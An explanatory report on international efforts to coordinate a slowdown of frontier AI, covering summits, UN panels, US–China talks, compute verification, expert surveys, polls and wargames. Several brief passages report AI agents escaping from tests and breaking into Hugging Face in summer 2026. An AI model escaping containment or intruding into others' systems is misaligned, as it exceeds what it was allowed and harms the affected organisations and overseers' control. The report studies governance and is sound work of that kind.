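The waiting period that Amodei proposed would slow American developers but leave foreign rivals free to continue. Limiting both would take an agreement between governments. Since 2023, governments have discussed the dangers of AI at four summits, at the United Nations and in direct talks between the United States and China.

Deliberation is supposed to lead to shared rules in five steps. Suppose the United States and China wanted to limit the use of AI in AI research. They would first establish the facts, such as how much of that research AI already does in each country. They would then have to agree on the dangers, above all on whether a loss of control is likely enough to justify giving up some progress. Next, they could set a threshold, a measurable point at which both must slow down. They would then need a way to verify compliance, and finally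 a way to enforce the rules that leaves a country worse off if it cheats, for instance through trade restrictions.

The order matters because a government that thinks the danger is imaginary won't accept a threshold, and inspectors can't check a limit that nobody has defined. But negotiators don't need full agreement on one step before starting the next. The Montreal Protocol set a first limit, and its parties tightened it as the evidence improved.

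The table shows how far each process had got by early December 2026.

| | Facts | Dangers | Thresholds | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Commissioned a scientific report | Recognised severe risks in 2023, with less emphasis later | Left to companies | None | None |
| International AI Safety Report | Its main purpose | Describes them in detail | None, by design | None | None |
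| UN panel and Global Dialogue | First report in July 2026 | Governments and other participants had different priorities | None | None | None |
| US–China talks | Agreement to exchange views | Some shared concerns, such as military use | A spoken understanding on military use, none on development | None announced | None |

### Four summits

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, reached what the UK government (2023) called a shared understanding of the opportunities and risks of the most advanced AI. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) affirmed that developers should design, build and use AI safely. The declaration was real progress on recognising the dangers, but it set no limits or penalties.

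The next day, ten countries, the EU and ten companies discussed how governments and developers could work together on testing AI models. China had just joined the declaration but is not listed among the participants in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Some of the cooperation on testing has lasted. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI made agreements with the US government's testing centre in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let the centre evaluate models before release.

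At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments, which EA Crux Project's *International Coordination Mechanisms* lists as non-binding. They promised to publish safety frameworks, to define the point at which a risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. Many companies published frameworks, but several leading signatories later weakened their promises to pause. Governments also hoped to propose common thresholds by the next summit, in Paris, but the summit produced none.

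The Seoul summit also led to a network of government AI safety institutes. At its first meeting, in November 2024, delegates pledged $11 million for research into safeguards against fraud and non-consensual deepfakes, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). They also tested a model together in several languages. Joint tests are useful preparation for verification, because countries can't enforce a threshold if their testers get different results from the same model. But China did not belong to the network, so American and Chinese testers gained no practice working together.

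In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry, while the British government thought the text lacked both practical clarity and sufficient attention to national security.

The United States became a signatory again in Delhi in February 2026. Eighty-six countries, again including China, and two international organisations supported the declaration. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that it contained no concrete commitments, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capabilities. A government gives up very little by signing such a text, so the American signature is weak evidence of a change of policy.

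One international AI treaty is legally binding. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened it for signature in September 2024. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and doesn't limit how fast anyone may develop AI.

### Two scientific assessments

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which has probably been the most useful product of the summits. Its second edition appeared in February 2026. Outside specialists review early drafts. Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations then comment on a combined draft, as do senior scientists, companies and civil society groups. Bengio and colleagues consider the comments but have full discretion over the text, and they make no policy recommendations.

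This differs from the UN's climate panel, where governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The AI report's writers can work faster and don't have to weaken a finding to satisfy a government. But no government has committed itself to the findings. The list of countries that nominated reviewers for the second edition includes China but not the United States, although many American researchers and companies contributed.

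The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all five UN regions. Its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and the journalist Maria Ressa. In its first report, in July 2026, the panel found that the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

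Both assessments identify gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before they release a system. This agreement is encouraging, but it would be stronger evidence if the two bodies' leadership did not overlap. An annual assessment also becomes outdated quickly. At the panel's doubling rate, the tasks AI can handle become 3.3 to 8 times as long between annual reports. Between reports, the panel plans to publish shorter briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance measures, but none on loss of control.

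Governments discussed the panel's findings at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned there that societies were undergoing an experiment "without a plan, and without consent", according to United Nations in Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust*. In their summary, the co-chairs reported growing agreement that countries need to be able to develop and govern AI as well as access it, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. This aim is reasonable, but it doesn't establish when a leading developer should slow down.

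The Dialogue may end before it gets that far. The General Assembly gave the scientific panel a three-year term but authorised only one more session of the Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, which have the most capable AI developers, have also talked directly. According to Fudan University, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* notes that little further cooperation followed until 2026.

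Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to new talks in Beijing in May 2026. In September, during Xi's visit to Washington, they set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI) and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Before the presidents' next meeting, in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks were also meant for sharing good practices for testing advanced models.

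An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If one of the American models that escaped from tests in the summer had broken into a Chinese power company, Beijing might have taken the intrusion for an attack, and a prompt explanation could have prevented retaliation. But the channel needs people who can answer technical questions and have the authority to act. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that no public statement explained who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* names nine American offices and agencies with some role in governing advanced AI. None is clearly in charge of evaluating models, deciding on releases or negotiating with China about the risks.

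Trump and Xi agreed at their November meeting in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent, whose account is reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. An outsider can't easily tell whether an officer has weighed a decision or has spent two seconds approving a machine's recommendation.

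The understanding also covers military uses of AI but not how fast companies develop it. The Center for American Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, had urged the two governments to discuss the pace of AI development at their September talks. But before Xi's visit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead* reports that both presidents had resisted calls to slow development.

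In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent abroad. Bessent said keeping the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. China's commerce ministry said the restrictions violated the presidents' understandings. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

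### Who takes part

Talks between the United States and China leave out the other 191 members of the United Nations, and even the 2023 Bletchley summit included only about one country in seven. One objection to international deliberation is therefore that a few powerful states write the rules for everyone else. Another is that larger meetings merely ratify what those states already want.

The UN Dialogue largely answers the complaint about exclusion. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. In a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, participants saw the Dialogue as the first real opportunity for governments in the Global South to influence global AI governance. Those governments had different concerns from many safety researchers. In the consultations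 before the meeting, which drew over 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first.

The evidence on ratification is mixed. The Delhi declaration fits the objection, since the United States and China could both sign it without changing anything they were doing. The UN process fits it less well. The United States sent only a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and growth, and the Dialogue went ahead anyway. But other countries can't slow the race without the United States and China, and participants in the same discussion doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the two first cooperated on specific issues.

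Smaller countries also face a choice between rival groups. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. The organization had no Western members and few African ones. The American-led Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals, had 24 signatories by the end of June. Neither group sets a limit on AI development. A country that depends on one of them for chips or models may hesitate to criticise that group's sponsor.

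Broad participation matters less for slowing the race than for fairness. The UN panel found that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, so a deal between the two could cover most of that power. They would still need help from Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which make chips or the machines that produce them, and from the many other countries that host data centres. Everyone else would also bear the consequences if the two governments set the limit too high.

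### Employees ask for the tools

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

The signatories wrote that AI might soon speed up its own development beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that the tools for a coordinated slowdown don't exist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Mowshowitz), but did not ask for a slowdown now.

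This is useful evidence about the people closest to the technology, many of whom would lose money if development slowed. OpenAI as a company also endorsed the aim, and Altman had said after the break-ins that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But asking for tools is much easier than using them, and a company can support research into pacing while still racing.

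Fist and colleagues, responding to the letter, describe one way pacing might work. Governments would define the point at which automated AI research poses severe risks. If a company passed that point, incentives would lead it to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. They are not certain that pacing would do more good than harm, but they think this version will be impossible without preparation. They also want the United States to extend its lead over China to gain time and bargaining power. A longer lead could hinder the diplomacy they recommend, as America's nuclear lead did during the Baruch Plan talks.

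### What inspectors could check

Very large training runs are the easiest thing to verify. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the American state laws, would take 100,000 advanced chips 29 days if each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. If each chip, with its cooling and other equipment, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the data centre needs 140 megawatts, as much as more than 100,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph the building and its cooling equipment, and the electricity supplier knows how much power it uses. Only a few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors could start from sales records and then count the chips on site.

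A run of 10²⁴ operations would need only 1,000 chips for the same 29 days and would draw 1.4 megawatts, which would not stand out in an industrial area. Such a run is less worrying today, but better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given ability. If the requirement halved every year, after three years a run of about 10²⁵ operations would produce what had previously taken 10²⁶. Inspectors can't detect an algorithm by satellite, and an engineer can carry one across a border in a notebook. A threshold based on computing power would therefore have to fall regularly.

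The count can also miss chips. The Institute for Progress had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centres abroad and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. The new American restrictions target both. Inspectors could find the rented chips if the host countries cooperated, but smuggled ones are harder to trace. In a country with a million advanced chips, 7 per cent would be 70,000, enough to complete the 10²⁶ run in about 41 days.

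Finding out what known chips are used for is a separate problem. A data centre can use similar amounts of power whether it is training a model, serving customers or running AI agents that do research. The pattern of activity on the chips may not distinguish these uses either, because much of modern training consists of letting a model attempt tasks and learn from the results, which looks much like serving customers. Internal use is therefore among the hardest things to verify, although it matters most for an agreement on automated AI research.

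Researchers have proposed a partial solution. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model and gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that would no longer match if anybody altered the copy. Later, the inspectors choose stretches of the training at random, and the developer repeats them in a secure facility. The results should match the saved copies, apart from small differences that occur whenever anyone repeats such a calculation. If 5 per cent of the stretches are false, checking 60 gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false stretch. The inspectors never have to take the model away, which matters to a developer that fears theft. However, the method can't detect work on chips that the developer never declared.

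Counting chips and visiting data centres need little new technology and could probably begin within months of an agreement. Monitoring devices that attach to existing chips would take perhaps a year or more, because each side would want time to try to break them. Building the monitoring into new chips would probably take several years, since designing and manufacturing a chip takes two or three years.

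After that, rapid growth in computing power would help the feature spread. If the world's computing power doubled every year and all new chips had the feature, half of all computing power would have it after one year and three-quarters after two. Inspectors would still have to check the older chips.

### Whether talks can keep up

The most common complaint about international talks is that AI advances faster than diplomacy, and the dates support it. The last column of the table below shows how much longer the software tasks AI can handle would have become during each wait if their length doubled every four to seven months, the UN panel's figure.

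| Process | Proposal or mandate | First meeting or result | Wait | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump–Xi talks | May 2026 | Dialogue and incident channel announced, September 2026 | 4 months | 1.5 to 2 times |
| Biden–Xi talks | November 2023 | First meeting, May 2024 | 6 months | 1.8 to 2.8 times |
| Network of AI safety institutes | May 2024 | First meeting, November 2024 | 6 months | 1.8 to 2.8 times |
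| World AI Cooperation Organization | July 2025 | Founding agreement, July 2026 | 12 months | 3.3 to 8 times |
| International AI Safety Report | November 2023 | First full edition, January 2025 | 14 months | 4 to 11 times |
| UN Global Dialogue | September 2024 | First session, July 2026 | 22 months | 9 to 45 times |

Small groups have moved faster than large ones, but three years after Bletchley, none of these processes has produced a binding limit on development. Politics also delayed the second set of US–China talks. Officials who met in May 2024 could have met again that summer, but their governments took two years to agree to new talks.

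Supporters of talks reply that preparation lets governments agree quickly once a crisis has changed their minds. Mowshowitz argues that without groundwork, countries will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, make a similar case for regular contact between Washington and Beijing.

The nuclear test ban offers some support for this reply. In 1958, Western and Soviet scientists met in Geneva to work out how to detect nuclear explosions, and negotiations on a test ban began that autumn and dragged on for years. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, both sides were more willing to compromise, and in July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators completed a treaty in less than two weeks. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each country could detect with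 its own instruments. It left out underground tests because the negotiators could not agree on inspections.

Even with five years of preparation, nine months passed between the crisis and the treaty. At the UN panel's rate, the tasks AI can handle would become 2.4 to 4.8 times as long in that time. A hurried AI agreement might also follow the same pattern, covering large training runs, which are visible, but not the internal use of AI for research. The reply also assumes that the first great AI crisis will frighten governments but leave them able to act.

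## Surveys, expert panels and simulated crises

To learn how companies and governments might behave when transformative AI is near, researchers have asked experts for probabilities, polled the public and had people role-play the AI race in tabletop exercises.

### What 272 experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's answers in between. The answers are anonymous, which makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. An expert who gives a disaster a 30 per cent probability might learn that most others said 10 per cent, read their reasons, and revise the figure or keep it.

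The 272 experts came from 37 countries, though 79 per cent were from Europe or North America. Each had at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts finished all three. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm it could cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risks.

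| Risk | Probability of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Competitive dynamics, the study's term for racing, tied with the first two risks for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. Pragmatic efforts reduce its estimated probability of catastrophe by more than half, but reduce that of power centralisation by only about two-fifths. This is mild evidence against the single-winner strategy, which accepts more concentrated power to end the race. The evidence is only mild because the study left the efforts almost undefined, so one expert may have imagined larger fines and another a treaty.

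"Catastrophe" is also defined broadly here, as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage, so an expert who feared one very expensive cyberattack could give the same answer as one who feared millions of deaths. These percentages are therefore not comparable with the 75 per cent in Gan's model, where a catastrophe wipes out every developer's stake.

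The experts also rated how responsible each group was for addressing each risk. Developers of general-purpose models and governance bodies, such as regulators, got median ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly every risk. Users and the affected public mostly got 2 or 3, although the experts considered them the most vulnerable. Companies that supply computing power and data also got fairly low ratings, which is a little surprising because chips and data centres are among the few things inspectors could start checking soon.

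Saeri and colleagues argue that voluntary action by developers is not enough, and point to regulation, liability and compulsory insurance as possible remedies. The panel did not vote on these claims. It judged who should act, but not which measures would work, so the study can't show whether markets or regulators would do better.

People who volunteer for a study of AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and the participants rated only the risks in their own specialities. When all participants could pick their top three concerns from the full list of 24 risks, 23.5 per cent chose power centralisation, which came second, and competitive dynamics was not in the top five.

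### Which strategy for which future

The best strategy may depend on facts that nobody knows yet. A structured comparison from December 2024 looks at two of them: how hard it is to align transformative AI and how long it will take to arrive. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists this comparison among the work most similar to its own.

The comparison has three options, and leaving the matter to markets is not one of them. Under cooperative development, national and international rules keep trustworthy developers ahead, and their aligned systems help defend everyone against dangerous ones. Strategic advantage is a single-winner strategy in which the United States, alone or with allies, takes over AI development and races to a dominant position. A global moratorium stops or slows frontier development everywhere until alignment catches up.

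| | Under 5 years to transformative AI | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alignment is easy** | Strategic advantage, or a moratorium if time is extremely short | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| **Moderately hard** | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Cooperative development with unusually strong rules, or in some cases strategic advantage | Cooperative development |
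| **Very hard** | Moratorium | Moratorium | Cooperative development |

With a few years left, a national lead is attractive because negotiations might not finish in time. Stopping looks better again in the top left cell, where almost no time is left, because even well-aligned systems could enable terrorism or provoke a war before anybody had prepared.

The table assumes that all three options are feasible and that the reader has no prior preference among them. Anyone who expects a national project to provoke China, as Hadshar and Davidson fear it might, should choose strategic advantage in fewer cells. Strategic advantage is also the hardest of the three to abandon, because rivals who have started racing may not trust an offer to cooperate.

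Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants the world to be able to stop AI development. They expect superintelligence built in the near future to escape human control by default, and they rate four possible futures by how dangerous each would be.

| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Permanent bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
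| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch development by companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

In the last of these futures, states keep AI progress slow by threatening to sabotage any rival project that gets too far ahead. This deterrence is stable only while each side can see and damage the other's projects.

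Barnett and Scher favour the halt. They would first build an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and chip controls that would let governments stop dangerous development when they chose to. The halt could last decades.

The low ratings apply to a halt that works, and the difficulty of achieving one is listed separately as a drawback. Suppose a working halt leaves a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, a national project 30 per cent and light-touch development 40 per cent, and that a failed attempt at a halt leads back to light-touch development. Trying for a halt is then better than a national project only if it has at least a 29 per cent chance of success. The off switch is easier to defend than the halt because governments that build it can still decide not to use it, and the same controls would help against terrorists.

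Events since these analyses have mainly changed the expected timeline. AI has advanced faster than most forecasters expected, which makes the left-hand column of the first table more relevant. In that column, the choice between racing and stopping depends heavily on how hard alignment is, which researchers still disagree about. The break-ins of summer 2026 showed that current models can be reckless, but not whether anyone could control a superintelligence. The December 2024 comparison also rated cooperative development the easiest option to enact and a moratorium the hardest, so shorter timelines favour the options that governments are least prepared for.

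US regulation of AI development is also somewhat less light-touch than it was in May 2025, given the new state laws and the order that took Fable 5 offline. Washington and Beijing are talking again, but a halt has not become much easier because both presidents have resisted slowing down.

### What the public wants

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) describes a poll of 2,140 US adults on 24–28 September, just before company leaders signed the White House Accord. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64 per cent of respondents said AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow". Majorities of both Democrats (76 per cent) and Republicans (54 per cent) said "too fast".

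About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September, found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

In an October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65 per cent a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, and 33 per cent a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Yet 50 per cent said AI was good for them personally.

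Americans are much less sure whom to trust with the problem. In the AP-NORC poll, 31 per cent approved of President Trump's handling of AI, and 39 per cent said they could trust neither party to do a good job. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) writes that nearly eight in ten Americans think government regulation of AI is urgent, and cites a survey in which people trusted independent experts more than either the federal government or the industry. This preference fits independent auditing better than self-regulation by companies. It is also a problem for supporters of a national project, who would need the public to trust the government with far more than inspections.

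These polls are good evidence that legislators could restrain AI without losing many votes, but weak evidence about how much restraint people would accept. The question about speed doesn't mention any downside to slowing down. Some of the 64 per cent may be thinking of their jobs or a new data centre nearby, and might answer differently if they thought slowing down would let China take the lead.

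Opinion also varies between countries. In spring 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited or more concerned. About half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited, compared with 16 per cent in South Korea. Pew also asked whom people trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 53 per cent trusted the European Union, compared with 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China, the two countries whose agreement matters most for slowing the race.

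### Citizens who hear the arguments first

A deliberative poll is meant to find out what people would think if they had time to consider a question. The organisers first survey a random sample of people. The participants then read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups, question experts and answer the same survey again. A citizens' assembly selects its members and runs discussions in much the same way, but the members usually write joint recommendations.

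The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 deliberative poll on Colorado's AI law, with 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. The lab compared them with control groups, which help separate the effect of deliberation from other causes of opinion change. For example, if support for a rule rose from 50 to 62 per cent among participants, but also rose from 50 to 54 per cent in the control group because of a scandal in the news, deliberation would account for only 8 of the 12 points.

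Small groups also limit what such a poll can show. With 202 people chosen at random, a result near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, and with 52 people the margin is about 14. A modest change of opinion in Colorado could therefore be due to chance. The poll also covered algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, not racing between frontier developers.

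Governments and companies have more often promised to listen to such groups than to follow their recommendations. In November 2026, about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 EU countries gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on strengthening democracy, after three sessions that covered AI among other topics. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that the Commission said the proposals would inform its work, so it can still reject any of them. Microsoft and DoorDash have joined an industry-wide forum on AI agents run by the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, but they can also ignore its results.

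In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore goes much further, arguing for a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. The size of such an assembly need not be an obstacle. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* mentions an earlier forum on bullying in virtual worlds that brought together more than 6,300 people from 32 countries.

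Lack of power is a bigger problem. An assembly independent of governments could choose a speed limit that favoured no country or company, but it couldn't inspect a data centre or punish a developer that ignored the limit. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to make citizens' deliberation part of international AI governance, has a more modest proposal. In July it published recommendations for the next UN Global Dialogue. Such deliberation could still help negotiators by showing whether people want to slow down even after a serious discussion of China.

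### Crises around a table

In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the race to transformative AI, four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two large technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, such as a treaty or a cyberattack, and decides how to divide its AI research. It can keep either choice secret. A facilitator then works out what happens, often by rolling dice.

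In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) reviewed 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, usually with 8 to 12 players. At least 39 of the games included people working or training in AI development or governance.

The companies usually started racing. They told governments that safety was important, but often neglected it in their own research until the end. Stealing model weights or research secrets was one of the most common moves. Near the end, the team or alliance in second place sometimes attacked the leader to prevent it from deploying its AI. In almost all the games, the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team the option to delay for safety reasons, but no team took it.

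In the games, agreements to slow down or to develop AI jointly were rare and fragile. After a treaty, the facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one party did not comply. The games that went well almost always involved coordination between rivals, and sometimes a pause before developing the most advanced AI.

Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) took the games as support for the fear that competition leads to reckless adoption of unsafe technology. But some of the patterns follow from the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early, and then observed that governments were slow and reactive. They also set AI progress in the game to be faster than they expected, although actual progress turned out closer to the game than to their forecasts.

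The rule about treaties has a similar effect. If each of four parties has a 30 per cent chance of cheating, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one cheats is 76 per cent. Asking each player privately, at a set moment, whether they want to cheat may also suggest the idea to them. Real governments can cheat in secret too, but unlike the players, they expect to deal with each other again.

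Gruetzemacher and colleagues also acknowledge that the three facilitators who supplied the observations had designed the game, run it and written the paper, and that they had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Nearly half of the games took place in Britain and none of the in-person ones took place in China, so the facilitators' impression that China usually behaved more responsibly than the United States in the games is weak evidence of how Beijing would act.

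The teams' refusal to wait is the most interesting result, because the rules allowed them to wait. But the rules also rewarded winning, and no player risked dying in an accident, so either could explain the refusal. Real companies have since shown some restraint, as when Anthropic delayed a training run, though less was at stake than in the game's final deployment. Other designers could test these explanations by changing one rule at a time, as researchers do in laboratory race games. If teams still refused to wait without a reward for finishing first, their refusal would be much stronger evidence of how people behave.

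### The record of AI forecasts

Panels, scenario tables and games all rely on estimates of how fast AI will advance, and those estimates have been poor. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

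In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that AI had solved one. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent. Todd also expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 per cent by September.

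An older example shows that a forecast can be wrong even when most of its reasoning is sound. In 2020, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated that human-level AI would arrive around the 2050s, based on how much computation it would need and how quickly developers would get it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra with predicting the AI boom and the importance of computing power, but considers the date about twenty years too late.

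Some forecasters have instead overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, described an extremely rapid takeoff. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65 per cent as fast as the scenario predicted, and a preliminary update in July raised this to about 75 per cent. The scenario was still closer to the actual pace than most cautious forecasts.

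Many of the misses happened because progress sped up in 2024 and forecasters were unsure whether the faster trend would last. These misses are closer to one large error than to a dozen independent ones. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment. The misses therefore do not justify moving all AI forecasts forward by decades.

The Delphi panel finished answering in November 2025. AI's score on FrontierMath then rose from 40 per cent at the end of that year to 94 per cent in September 2026, so the panel's five-year probabilities may be too low for harms that depend mainly on what AI can do, such as cyberattacks. The forecasting record gives much less reason to raise or lower the probabilities of harms that also depend on how companies, voters and governments respond.
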